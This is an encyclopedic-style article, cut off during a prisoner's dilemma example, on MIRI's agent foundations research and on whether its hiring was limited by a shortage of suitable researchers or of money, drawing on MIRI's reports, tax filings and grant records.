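# MIRI's hiring bar and the claimed shortage of agent foundations researchers

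## MIRI and the research it was hiring for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. From 2013 to 2024 it employed a small group of researchers on the mathematics of AI alignment, the problem of making such systems pursue what their makers intend. At several points MIRI said it had more trouble finding people who could do this research than finding money to pay them. In some other years it said a lack of money limited its work.

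The claimed shortage has two main possible explanations. Suitable people may have been rare, or MIRI's hiring bar (the abilities, interests and judgements a candidate had to show to be offered a research post) may have measured agreement with MIRI's own taste in problems. In the second case, there may have been plenty of able mathematicians whom MIRI would not have hired. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what the research was and how few people MIRI ever had doing it.

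### From outreach to mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to believe this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem, now better known as alignment.

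For years afterwards research was a sideline. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in the Friendly AI part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that from 2006 until early 2013 most of the institute's effort went into outreach, such as the Singularity Summit (a conference) and the Sequences (a long run of essays by Yudkowsky). In early 2013 the staff decided they had done enough outreach, and the institute took its present name and made technical research its main work. In the operations part of the review, Muehlhauser dated the change to eight months before December 2013, or around April.

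He roughly estimated that MIRI put out about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as it had from 2000 to 2012 combined. He added that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress in those earlier years, most of it unpublished. A footnote in the same review gives the working definition of the field as "what Yudkowsky thinks of as Friendly AI research". Outsiders such as Wei Dai and Vladimir Slepnev had done much of the recent work on decision theory, but the list of problems MIRI began hiring for was largely Yudkowsky's.

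### The agent foundations agenda

MIRI released its first research agenda in late 2014 and early 2015. The overview paper was originally called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, but MIRI later renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Malo Bourgon (2016) explained in *2015 in Review* that the new title was meant to make clear that this was one approach to alignment among several. Agent foundations is mathematical research into what it means for an agent to reason, make decisions and have goals when it is part of the world it reasons about. The agenda grouped its open problems under three headings: high reliability, error tolerance (keeping a system open to correction when its designers have made mistakes) and value specification (getting the right goals into it).

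MIRI worked on these problems for the sake of what Nate Soares called "deconfusion", which meant making a topic clear enough to think about without talking nonsense. Soares, who joined as a researcher in 2014 and became executive director in 2015, explained this purpose in MIRI's *2018 Update*. Solving the problems would not have shown anyone how to build a safe machine, and MIRI did not expect it to. Soares gave the example of infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but need not confuse an ordinary student today, because later mathematicians worked out concepts that people can teach one another. Yudkowsky made the same point with a story about people trying to land on the Moon before they have calculus or Newtonian mechanics.

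Three problem areas, all under the heading of high reliability, give the flavour of the work.

**Decision theory for an agent inside its world.** The usual way to choose an action is to ask what would happen after each available one and take the best. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares imagines a deterministic computer program that is the whole universe, with the agent as one function inside it. In his example, action Two leads to a middling outcome and action Three to the best one, but the agent has a faulty model and returns Two. We want to say that Three would have been better, but the agent was always going to return Two, so it is unclear what "would have" means. Soares claimed that nobody could answer this in general, even given full knowledge of the program and unlimited computing power.

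**Logical uncertainty.** Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Soares's counterexample is someone who knows exactly how a Rube Goldberg machine works but has no time to deduce which of two chutes the ball will leave by. The researchers wanted a theory of what probability that person should assign to each chute.

**Self-reference.** An AI system that rewrites itself or builds a successor has to trust reasoning that it cannot check line by line in advance. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system of ordinary strength cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An agent that acts only on proofs therefore cannot straightforwardly certify a successor that reasons just as it does. MIRI's names for these problems include "Vingean reflection" and "tiling agents".

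Progress meant proving theorems, which were often only partial results. Bourgon describes two demands that a good theory of logical uncertainty should meet. Its probabilities should respect known logical relations, so if a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, then P(3) + P(7) ≤ 1. They should also reflect patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of π the reasoner expects 3s and 8s equally often, even without a proof. By early 2016 MIRI had one algorithm for each demand, but the two seemed incompatible. Work on meeting both at once led to logical induction, which Soares later listed among MIRI's successes.

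In work on self-reference, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar gave a machine-checked proof that one can specify an infinite chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, provided that none can keep delegating a task forever. MIRI's staff disagreed about what more a real system would need. In decision theory, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. He used it to show that programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without being exploitable.

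None of this required a candidate to have built an AI system. Soares wrote that the research looked much more like pure mathematics than software engineering, and Muehlhauser reported that he could find earlier related work, in fields such as game theory, philosophy and computer science, for every open problem Yudkowsky had described. Muehlhauser thought that many good logicians could contribute something, but that people who took up the problems purely as mathematics tended to drift towards questions of no use to MIRI. So the job already required judgement about which questions mattered, as well as mathematical skill.

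### How many people did the work

At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. MIRI (2014) announced two more researchers, Fallenstein and Soares, in March 2014. Patrick LaVictoire joined in March 2015, and that month MIRI's *2014 Review* (2015) counted four full-time technical researchers "instead of just one". Jessica Taylor, Critch and Scott Garrabrant joined later that year, and Soares left research to run the institute. The team grew from three to six over 2015, by Bourgon's count.

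After that the numbers become patchy. MIRI slowed its growth in 2016, according to its *2016 in Review* (2017). In August of that year, MIRI (2016) announced that Abram Demski had signed on and would start after finishing his doctorate in computer science. In 2017 it hired Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff, both from Google. The next total is from December 2019, when MIRI (2019) said in its fundraiser that donors had helped it double its research team in two years. The detailed figures in the post fall a little short of that. MIRI had eight more research staff than at the end of 2017, and a ninth, due in February 2020, would bring the total to 20. If the eight is a net figure, the team grew from about 11 to 19.

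| Date | Researchers | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2013 | 1 | Yudkowsky | MIRI's 2013 review |
| End of 2014 | 3 | Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Soares | Bourgon |
| March 2015 | 4 | The same three and LaVictoire | MIRI's 2014 review |
| End of 2015 | 6 | Four hires during the year, less Soares | Bourgon |
| End of 2016 | No figure found | Growth slowed during the year | MIRI's 2016 review |
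| End of 2017 | About 11 | All research staff, by subtraction from the 2019 figures | MIRI's 2019 fundraiser |
| End of 2018 | No figure found | | |
| December 2019 | 19 | All research staff, by subtraction; 20 expected from February 2020 | MIRI's 2019 fundraiser |
| End of 2020 | No figure found | | |
| End of 2021 | No figure found | Agent foundations team unchanged in size | MIRI's 2024 strategy update |
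| End of 2022 | No figure found | Agent foundations team unchanged in size | MIRI's 2024 strategy update |
| End of 2023 | No figure found | | |
| June 2024 | No figure found | Agent foundations team leaves at the end of the month | MIRI's June 2024 newsletter |

The table's early and late rows count different groups. In 2015 agent foundations was MIRI's whole research programme, so the team of six is a fair measure of how many people worked on it. The 2017 and 2019 totals include all research staff, even those hired for a second, quite different programme. The agent foundations team therefore had at most twenty people in early 2020, and probably far fewer. The table also leaves out part-time collaborators. From 2015 MIRI paid research associates based at other institutions, and Bourgon names seven who made significant contributions that year, including Demski and Garrabrant.

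### The second programme and the end of the team

MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting new lines of research while continuing with agent foundations. For the new work, staff wrote software, much of it in Haskell, to test their ideas about how a more transparent kind of AI might reason. Soares said in the *2018 Update* that MIRI could now make use of good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas before it had only known how to speed up its research with "a (relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) says that the new lines were much easier to hire for, so growth in MIRI's headcount after 2017 is weak evidence that agent foundations researchers had become easier to find.

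In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI kept on the separate agent foundations team at a smaller scale of support but, by its own later account, made no effort to expand it in 2021 and 2022. An unfilled place on the team in 2015 may be evidence about the supply of researchers, but from 2021 MIRI was not trying to fill one.

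Meanwhile the leadership was losing hope in technical alignment work altogether. MIRI (2024) says in an end-of-year update that it first cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023. It says the research, both at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Two developments in 2023 also encouraged the change. GPT-4 and its immediate predecessor impressed some of the staff more than they had expected, and politicians and the public proved more willing to listen to talk of human extinction. By the time of MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its top priority was public communication and policy change, and its goal was an international halt to frontier AI development.

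After the change, MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. According to the newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team, but as AI capabilities advanced they had grown steadily more doubtful that such work could produce significant results in the time left. Senior staff considered giving the team a different focus or making it a separate group with its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. MIRI also praised the team's "stellar work".

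Demski's account is blunter, though it differs more in tone than in substance. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), written a little over a month after he lost his job, he says that MIRI "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy, and that the process leading to the decision took up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He planned to continue the same research. Neither account gives a lack of recruits as the reason for ending the team. MIRI says its leadership no longer believed the work could succeed in time.

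By 2026 MIRI had shifted mainly to communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and to technical governance, where a separate team writes papers and comments on proposed AI rules. In March 2026 that team was inviting applications for new posts on its *Careers* page and pointing early-career researchers to outside mentoring programmes in which its members take part. It had also opened applications for a 2026 research fellowship of about eight weeks. One of the fellowship's main goals was to find full-time hires, according to *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025).

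## What "talent-constrained" means, and what MIRI said about itself

Two limits decide how many researchers an organisation can hire. It can take on only as many as it can pay, and only people who clear its bar and want the job. Write B for the money it has for researchers each year, w for what one researcher costs per year, and N for the number of candidates who clear the bar and would accept at that pay. Then

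hires = min(B / w, N),

rounded down to whole people. When N is the smaller number, the organisation is talent-constrained: it runs out of candidates while it still has money to spend. When B / w is smaller, it is funding-constrained and has to turn away people it would like to employ.

N depends on the salary and the hiring bar as well as on the number of able mathematicians. More of the people who clear the bar will leave their present jobs if the pay is higher, and raising the bar reduces the number who clear it. A complaint that there is nobody to hire is therefore always about a particular salary and bar, even if the speaker mentions neither.

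Suppose a research group has $600,000 a year to spend on researchers. All the figures in this table are imaginary.

| Imaginary case | Cost per researcher | Researchers the budget covers | Candidates who clear the bar and accept | Hires | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100,000 | 6 | 3 | 3 | Talent |
| Higher pay | $150,000 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Funding |
| Much higher pay | $200,000 | 3 | 6 | 3 | Funding |
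| Lower bar, original pay | $100,000 | 6 | 8 | 6 | Funding |

Initially, the group hires three people and leaves half its money unspent. If it raises pay to $150,000, two more candidates are willing to join, but the budget covers only four of the five. If it keeps the original pay and lowers the bar, it fills all six places and turns two people away. Either change turns a talent constraint into a funding constraint, even though the world has the same mathematicians as before.

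In the row for much higher pay, the group ends up with three researchers, the same as at the start, but its director would now complain about money instead of people. So we can't tell from the label alone whether changing pay would produce more research.

For MIRI, B has to mean what the institute could expect to sustain, which may be much less than its bank balance, because donations arrive irregularly while a researcher expects a salary for years. MIRI's managers thought about this in terms of runway, or how long their reserves would last. The formula also assumes that the organisation wants to hire everyone it can. If it has no plans to hire, neither limit constrains it.

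### MIRI's accounts

*Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of nonprofit tax filings, gives MIRI's income, spending and net assets for each year. The last column below is net assets divided by the following year's spending, a rough measure of runway.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end | Years of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.13M | $0.95M | $2.19M | 1.3 |
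| 2015 | $1.66M | $1.65M | $2.26M | 1.3 |
| 2016 | $2.36M | $1.76M | $3.10M | 1.5 |
| 2017 | $5.94M | $2.12M | $7.65M | 2.1 |
| 2018 | $5.71M | $3.66M | $8.91M | 1.5 |
| 2019 | $4.76M | $6.05M | $8.62M | 1.1 |
| 2020 | $7.84M | $7.72M | $9.56M | 1.4 |
| 2021 | $25.56M | $6.81M | $29.61M | 5.6 |
| 2022 | $1.91M | $5.33M | $23.76M | 3.5 |

MIRI's claim to be short of people rather than money holds up for mid-2015, 2017 and 2018. In 2016 MIRI said the opposite, though the accounts for that year support both views. In 2021 and 2022 it had years of funding but was not trying to grow the agent foundations team, so the claim does not apply. The years 2014 and 2019 are harder to classify.

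### 2014 and 2015

MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) gave three goals for the next six to twelve months: more research, more researchers, and heavy fundraising to pay for both. It did not rank people as scarcer than money. Its "stretch" fundraising target for the year was $1.7 million, and MIRI received $1,237,557 in contributions.

MIRI does not seem to have been short of money in 2014, when it spent less than it received. Soares later said that it had sent a number of donors to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, because that group had a much larger funding gap. A charity that badly needs money to hire does not usually do this. In the plan, MIRI also said that it had made its job offer to researchers more competitive and that it was the only place offering full-time jobs of this kind. If so, candidates were choosing between MIRI and quite different careers,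 which makes pay more important.

The clearest early statement comes from a public question-and-answer session on 11 June 2015, in Soares's second week as executive director. When asked whether recruits or funds were the greater bottleneck, Soares replied, "Right now we're talent-constrained". He expected this to change within about six months. Jessica Taylor was due to join in August, one or two other researchers were well along in the hiring process, and several workshops and a summer programme were coming up. He thought that if he hired a handful of people, MIRI would probably be funding-constrained again by the end of the year.

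MIRI's accounts support what he said. It made four research hires in 2015, and its income exceeded its spending by less than $7,000. The shortage of candidates that Soares described in June was real, but it affected a team of three people and seems to have lasted months rather than years.

Soares also mentioned that the researchers had limited time, which the formula leaves out. The three of them had to run workshops, assess possible recruits, attend conferences, do new research and write it up. He made enlarging the team his first priority because he thought everything else would stay blocked otherwise. Even with money and willing candidates, someone who understood the research had to find time to assess the candidates.

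When someone wanted to sort problems into funding-constrained and talent-constrained ones, Soares objected to the division. His reply appears to date from later in 2015, since he was writing as the person in charge of MIRI's hiring. He did say that MIRI had more trouble finding first-rate mathematicians excited about its approach than raising money, but he thought more money would make the talent problem much easier to solve.

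Soares's example was a search for a world-class researcher at $50,000 a year. If nobody suitable applies, the employer could be short of either talent or funds. In the terms used above, N is zero at $50,000 but could be higher at $150,000. Soares added that MIRI's salaries were above $50,000 by then, though they had not been the year before, and were still far below industry pay.

Pay was only part of his argument. With reliable funding he could have held seminars at Berkeley and Stanford and hired recruiters who knew the technical work well. He could also have created posts for visiting professors and postdocs, or a separate team with a different approach, which would have drawn on people MIRI was not then considering. He was unwilling to start such programmes without knowing he could pay the people they found. So a lack of money could keep N small, and anyone who saw only the lack of candidates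 would call MIRI talent-constrained.

The tax filings support his claim about pay. According to ProPublica, MIRI paid Soares $70,000 in both 2016 and 2017, and paid Yudkowsky $122,490 in 2016 and $125,000 in 2017. On the US tax form, charities also list up to five of their best-paid employees who earned more than $100,000. MIRI listed nobody outside its board and officers for 2014 to 2017, so every other researcher on the payroll presumably earned no more than $100,000. A shortage of researchers at those salaries is weaker evidence that such people are rare than a shortage at Google's salaries at the time would be.

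After the research team doubled, however, Malo Bourgon said in a 2015 interview that MIRI would not actively look for new researchers for the next six months. He said interested people should still get in touch and that MIRI planned to grow further later on. During such a pause, MIRI was not talent-constrained in the strict sense, regardless of how many mathematicians were available, because it was not trying to fill any positions.

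In the same interview, Bourgon suggested that a yearly donation would have to be hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, depending on the researcher, before MIRI preferred it to that person's own work. MIRI spent $1.65 million in all of 2015, which is less than the upper end of his range.

An employer can value a good employee highly even without a talent shortage, so that price does not prove there is one.

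Bourgon gave his estimate of a researcher's value just when MIRI had stopped looking for one. The gap between that estimate and MIRI's pay is more informative. If another researcher was worth several hundred thousand dollars a year to MIRI, and MIRI was paying less than $100,000, it had a strong reason to raise its offer until more candidates came forward. Either it could not afford to, or its managers doubted that higher pay would attract the people they wanted. Soares's remarks suggest he believed MIRI could not afford to.

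### 2016

In December 2016, Soares described MIRI as "still fairly funding-constrained", after a fundraiser that had aimed for at least $750,000 closed about $160,000 short. Donations in November and December made up the difference. He told donors that gifts in December and January would have an especially large effect on hiring in 2017 and 2018.

In August MIRI announced a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson, an entrepreneur and computational biologist. It was the second-largest donation in the institute's history. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, gave $500,000 soon afterwards. MIRI (2016) said the two gifts would help it double the research team again if other donors kept giving as they had in 2015.

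Open Philanthropy considered a much larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which it thought would close much of MIRI's funding gap and pay for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because it had doubts about the agent foundations research. At the time, MIRI had an annual budget of about $2 million and reserves of $2.4 million to $2.6 million.

This is the best evidence that money was limiting MIRI in 2016. But it rests on Open Philanthropy's estimate of what the money would buy, and Open Philanthropy's account names no candidates waiting for an offer. The extra researchers also would not all have worked on agent foundations. MIRI had opened a second agenda, on machine learning, that year. In October it said it had already signed on two agent foundations researchers and hoped to make its next couple of hires for the machine learning agenda.

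Dividing the declined grant's $1.5 million by four to six people also gives a rough cost of $250,000 to $375,000 per researcher, several times what MIRI paid most of them. Dividing MIRI's 2016 spending by the seven technical research staff it had that autumn gives about the lower figure. Much of the cost of a researcher therefore lay in offices, support staff, workshops and MIRI's other activities. On these figures, doubling a $70,000 salary would have raised the full cost of a researcher by little more than a quarter, so higher pay for new hires strained the budget less than one would expect from the salaries alone.

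Soares told Open Philanthropy that with a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and other staff. He would have put anything further into prizes for solving open problems, up to about $5 million. MIRI didn't have enough money for a team of 13 to 17 researchers, but in 2016 it also had no plan for using unlimited funding to keep adding researchers.

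MIRI's accounts show that its 2016 income exceeded its spending by nearly $600,000. It spent a little less than forecast because it took on fewer new researchers than planned. MIRI therefore does not seem to have been funding-constrained that year in the simple sense of the formula.

Runway explains part of this. In the autumn of 2016, MIRI had enough money for about 14 months at its expected 2017 spending, and Soares did not want to fall below a year. He could pay several more people for a while but could not confidently promise them salaries beyond that. MIRI was therefore short of dependable income, and it had also not found all the researchers it had budgeted for.

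### 2017 to 2020

In 2017 MIRI received almost three times as much money as it spent. Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years, after a well-regarded machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy said it now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. MIRI expected to spend most of the grant on salaries. A cryptocurrency investor gave another $1.01 million, and the winter fundraiser passed its highest target of $1.25 million.

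MIRI's account of itself changed accordingly. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, published in December 2017, said that the institute could now expand its research team quickly "if we can find suitable hires" and was generally happy to pay excellent applicants whatever salary they needed. It even suggested that long-standing supporters might consider giving to other projects that year. This is a talent constraint by the strict definition, and the offer on pay makes it more informative than the 2015 constraint.

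MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers for the new programme. It expected its budget to grow from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019.

The new income allows a rough test of the 2016 claim. Open Philanthropy was now giving MIRI $1.25 million a year, not far below the $1.5 million that was supposed to pay for four to six more researchers. If that many suitable people had been waiting, the team should soon have grown by about as many. Instead, *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* reports fewer net additions in 2017 than MIRI had budgeted for, because more research staff than usual had left. Eleven months later, MIRI (2018) reported that it had grown by only two research staff towards its target of ten.

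That counts against the idea that money alone had been holding the team back. The evidence is imperfect, because MIRI's leadership had changed its priorities and most of the new posts were for engineers. In 2018, MIRI might have been less interested in a mathematician it would gladly have hired in 2016.

In 2015 Nate Soares had worried that successful hiring would use up MIRI's money. In November 2018 he wrote that funding seemed less of a bottleneck than before, "though still something of a bottleneck". MIRI then had about a year and a half of reserves. Its budget estimates for 2019 ran from $4.4 million to $5.5 million, and the main uncertainty was how many researchers it would manage to hire.

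The extra money changed how MIRI recruited, as Soares had predicted. In 2018 MIRI ran eight all-expenses-paid workshops for computer scientists and a larger summer internship programme than it otherwise would have. It raised the pay of some existing staff who had asked for low salaries to save the institute money, and it paid senior technical people competitive salaries more often. It spent as much that year as it had forecast for 2019.

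Most of the visible rise in pay went to programmers. ProPublica lists $221,795 in 2018 for Edward Kmett, a well-known developer of the Haskell programming language, and $428,513 the year after. The only other employee on the 2018 list is Nick Tarleton, an engineer, at $104,917. Since the list had room for more names, the agent foundations researchers other than Yudkowsky were probably still earning less than $100,000 that year. MIRI's promise to pay what people needed may have been sincere, but the filings don't show that it had yet offered much higher salaries to the mathematicians it found hard to recruit.

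Some candidates may never have learned of the promise. Nate Soares said he had talked to a number of people who assumed a nonprofit could not pay them enough to live as they wished or support a family. He told them this was false. In the formula, N depends on the salary candidates expect, so it can stay low even after an employer becomes willing to pay more.

In 2018, MIRI said it was still hiring for agent foundations, but much more slowly than for engineering. The slower pace could equally reflect a shortage of suitable mathematicians or MIRI putting most of its recruiting effort into engineers. Telling which would require knowing how many agent foundations posts MIRI wanted to fill, and its target of ten is not broken down by programme.

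MIRI moved towards its hiring target slowly at first, then quickly. Its *2018 in review* (2019) reported that it had added three research staff by May 2019. By December, it had almost met the target and planned to add about ten more staff by the end of 2021 (MIRI, 2019). Staff salaries made up most of its costs, so spending rose with the headcount, to about $6 million in 2019 and a projected $6.8 million in 2020.

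In 2019, for the first time in these accounts, MIRI clearly spent more than it took in, by about $1.3 million. That winter it wanted another $1 million from donors to start 2020 with 15 to 18 months of reserves. It had found nearly as many engineering staff as it had planned for and was spending its money to employ them. It would be misleading to call the whole institute talent-constrained at this point, though agent foundations may still have been.

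Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records another grant to MIRI, of $2,652,500 over two years, awarded in February 2019. A grant of about $7.7 million followed in 2020. Together with the grants of 2016 and 2017, these total about $14.6 million. MIRI could thus plan several years ahead mainly because of a funder that had strong doubts about its research.

### 2021 and 2022

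The largest gift came after the 2017 research push had failed. In May 2021, MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced a gift of about $15.6 million from the cryptocurrency investor who had given $1.01 million in 2017. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a further $4.4 million the day before the announcement. The investor's gift was about fifty times the size of the Borgeson donation that had sped up MIRI's plans five years earlier.

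The investor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of the gift each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million or so from 2025. At the end of 2021, MIRI could not yet spend roughly $13.1 million of it. The rest of MIRI's $29.6 million in net assets came to about $16.5 million, which was still three times what it spent in 2022.

Meanwhile, MIRI's spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $6.8 million in 2021 and $5.3 million in 2022. Lack of money clearly did not keep the agent foundations team small in these years, when MIRI was not trying to expand it. Quoting MIRI's June 2015 or December 2017 statement as a description of the institute in 2022 applies it to a period when MIRI had stopped testing whether it was true.

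Pay had also risen, but too late to help with recruitment. ProPublica lists $179,782 for Scott Garrabrant in 2023, more than two and a half times what MIRI had paid its executive director in 2016. The following year, MIRI let the agent foundations team go. At the end of 2024, MIRI had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It was again unsure about its funding, this time because it did not know whether the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund communications and policy work.

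## The mix of skills and judgement MIRI wanted

The number of people MIRI could have hired depended on its requirements, which changed over the years. At first it wanted programmers. In a July 2001 mailing-list message, *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, Yudkowsky wrote that a part-time volunteer might handle some self-contained pieces of an AI system, but he expected the rest of the work to need "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team".

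Yudkowsky went into more detail in a 2003 web page called "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer", a seed AI being a system that can improve its own code. The blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) quotes parts of the page. He again separated some tasks from the deep problems. For those tasks he wanted "True Hackers" with programming ability, experience and a steady output, and he warned that there might be few such places for "nongeniuses". He thought some basic cognitive science would help but a doctorate in AI would not. He was tempted to call a doctorate "negatively useful", though he would not hold it against an applicant for ever. He said he had written much of the page to scare people away, and that the people he would end up hiring did not need to read all of it.

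None of the quoted passages mentions mathematics, so the page is a poor guide to whom MIRI wanted ten years later. In 2017 Yudkowsky told the blogger that he saw the page as a scientist might see an old paper whose conclusions he had moved past, and that this was different from retracting it. But the page may have put people off for years. One reader of LessWrong, a discussion site where many of MIRI's followers gathered, remembered it as advising anyone without a superhuman IQ to send money instead.

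Around December 2009, the institute invited visiting fellows to work on projects ranging from decision theory research to improving a wiki. In the invitation, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, it said that capable people had not got in touch because they were unsure they were good enough. If so, the number of applicants would understate the number of suitable candidates.

### Superhero mathematicians

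By mid-2012 the institute was looking for mathematicians. *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012) lists the main qualities that each member of a future research team would need:

- mathematical ability, probably at the level of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (a contest for school pupils), because the work would require a lot of new mathematics
- trustworthiness, because some of the results could be dangerous in the wrong hands
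- altruism
- determination
- a commitment to reducing AI risk strong enough to withstand offers from hedge funds or Google
- unusual rationality, partly to avoid philosophical confusion

The post calls people with all of these qualities "superhero mathematicians" and warns that the number of them on Earth "may be very close to 0", so MIRI would have to create some. Mathematical ability seemed the hardest quality to teach, so MIRI planned to start with people who had it, train them in rationality and AI risk, and give the most promising a three-month trial.

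Several readers objected to the olympiad standard. One, who had won a medal in a science olympiad, thought the questions were fairly easy. He said that many able people never enter such contests, and estimated that fewer than 500 people win medals each year. Another suggested looking at original research instead. Defenders of the standard answered that young people have rarely done any, and that when they have, a supervisor has often planned it. They also said the olympiad was only shorthand for a level of ability, and that most people at that level have no medal.

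Finding philosophical talent was a more serious difficulty. In the same discussion, one commenter argued that studying mathematics makes someone with philosophical talent a better philosopher, but that someone without it will just become a mathematician. Another asked him how to find such talent, and doubted that MIRI had worked on the problem very thoroughly. MIRI could use contests as a rough measure of mathematical ability, but had no similar way to judge whether someone could find the mathematics in a vague question.

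### Mathematicians for philosophical problems

MIRI needed that judgement because most of its problems were not yet mathematical. Louie Helm of MIRI, who compiled *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013) with some MIRI interns, had once assumed that Friendly AI was mostly programming but had come to see it as mostly mathematics. In the comments, Luke Muehlhauser explained that most of the open problems were still philosophical. He wrote that MIRI was "looking to hire great mathematicians" and expected to formalise the problems, perhaps inventing new mathematics on the way, and then solve the resulting mathematical problems.

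Muehlhauser's examples of turning philosophy into mathematics were Claude Shannon's theory of information and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with a vague question, what it means to choose sensibly between gambles, and replaced it with a few axioms. One, for example, is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They proved that anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if maximising an expected utility

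U = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ,

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and uᵢ is a number measuring how much the person wants it. Checking the proof takes ordinary mathematical skill. Choosing the axioms takes a sense of what "sensible" ought to mean, and a theorem about badly chosen axioms would be just as valid.

Muehlhauser's case for hiring mathematicians holds only if they are also good at this formalising step. One commenter gave a weaker reason, that non-mathematicians probably could not develop a mathematical theory at all. That is plausible, but it shows only that mathematical skill was necessary.

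The course list covered 22 subjects, with matching courses from four leading universities. About half were in mathematics, including set theory, logic, model theory, category theory and probability. The list also included a good deal of computer science, from functional programming to quantum computing, as well as cognitive science and the psychology of bias. Decision theory, which was central to several of MIRI's own problems, appeared only in a closing line of things to "also look into". A reader complained about the lack of game theory.

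Helm told students who already knew most of this material to get in touch, because "we rarely get contacted by aspiring Friendliness researchers" who did. The remark is good evidence that such people seldom wrote to MIRI but weaker evidence that they were rare, since someone who knew most of the 22 subjects also had to have heard of a small institute in Berkeley, care about its cause and think of writing. Helm suspected that some able readers did not realise how unusual they were, since he warned that students surrounded by equally clever people in a top mathematics programme might not feel special.

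### The shorter reading list

Soares replaced the course list with his research guide in November 2014. He said Helm's list covered subjects that seemed useful or at least relevant, while his own included only what a reader needed to follow MIRI's active research. The later version of the guide starts with set theory, computability and logic, and probability. It also recommends material on statistics, machine learning and AI, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. For readers interested in decision theory, it adds a textbook on that subject, some game theory, and provability logic, which studies what formal systems can prove about their own proofs.

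The guide covers much less than the course list did. It recommends four textbook chapters on computability and logic and five on probability theory. Soares told readers to learn the basics, choose one topic that interested them and study it in depth, skipping whatever they already knew. Established mathematicians and AI researchers could go straight to MIRI's papers. A good mathematics graduate could probably get through the basic chapters in a few months, so requiring this knowledge can't by itself have made suitable people very rare.

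When the guide first appeared, some readers objected that it had no textbook on AI, and Soares later added one. One reader, who was trying to build a generally intelligent system in his spare time, told Soares that research so far from practical programming was worthless to him. Soares replied that MIRI was still working out what it would mean to ask for a safe system, and that knowing the AI techniques of the day was helpful but not a prerequisite. So a strong record in machine learning did not count for much at MIRI in 2014, though it might have earned a candidate a high salary elsewhere.

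### Two programs that prove things about each other

One problem in the guide shows why MIRI wanted logic and decision theory together. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the game is symmetric.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so the standard advice is to defect. Two players who follow it get 1 point each, when they could have had 2 each if both had cooperated.

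Now suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before they move. A program might try to predict its opponent by running the opponent's code. But if the opponent does the same, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

A program called FairBot avoids this regress by looking for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs need a fixed formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. (Logicians know how to translate statements about programs and proofs into statements about numbers.) The notation □P means "Peano arithmetic proves P".

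Let F and G be two FairBots, and let

- A be the statement "F cooperates with G"
- B be the statement "G cooperates with F".

By the definition of FairBot, A is true exactly when □B is, and B is true exactly when □A is. F needs a proof about G, and G needs a proof about F, so it might seem that neither finds one and both defect.

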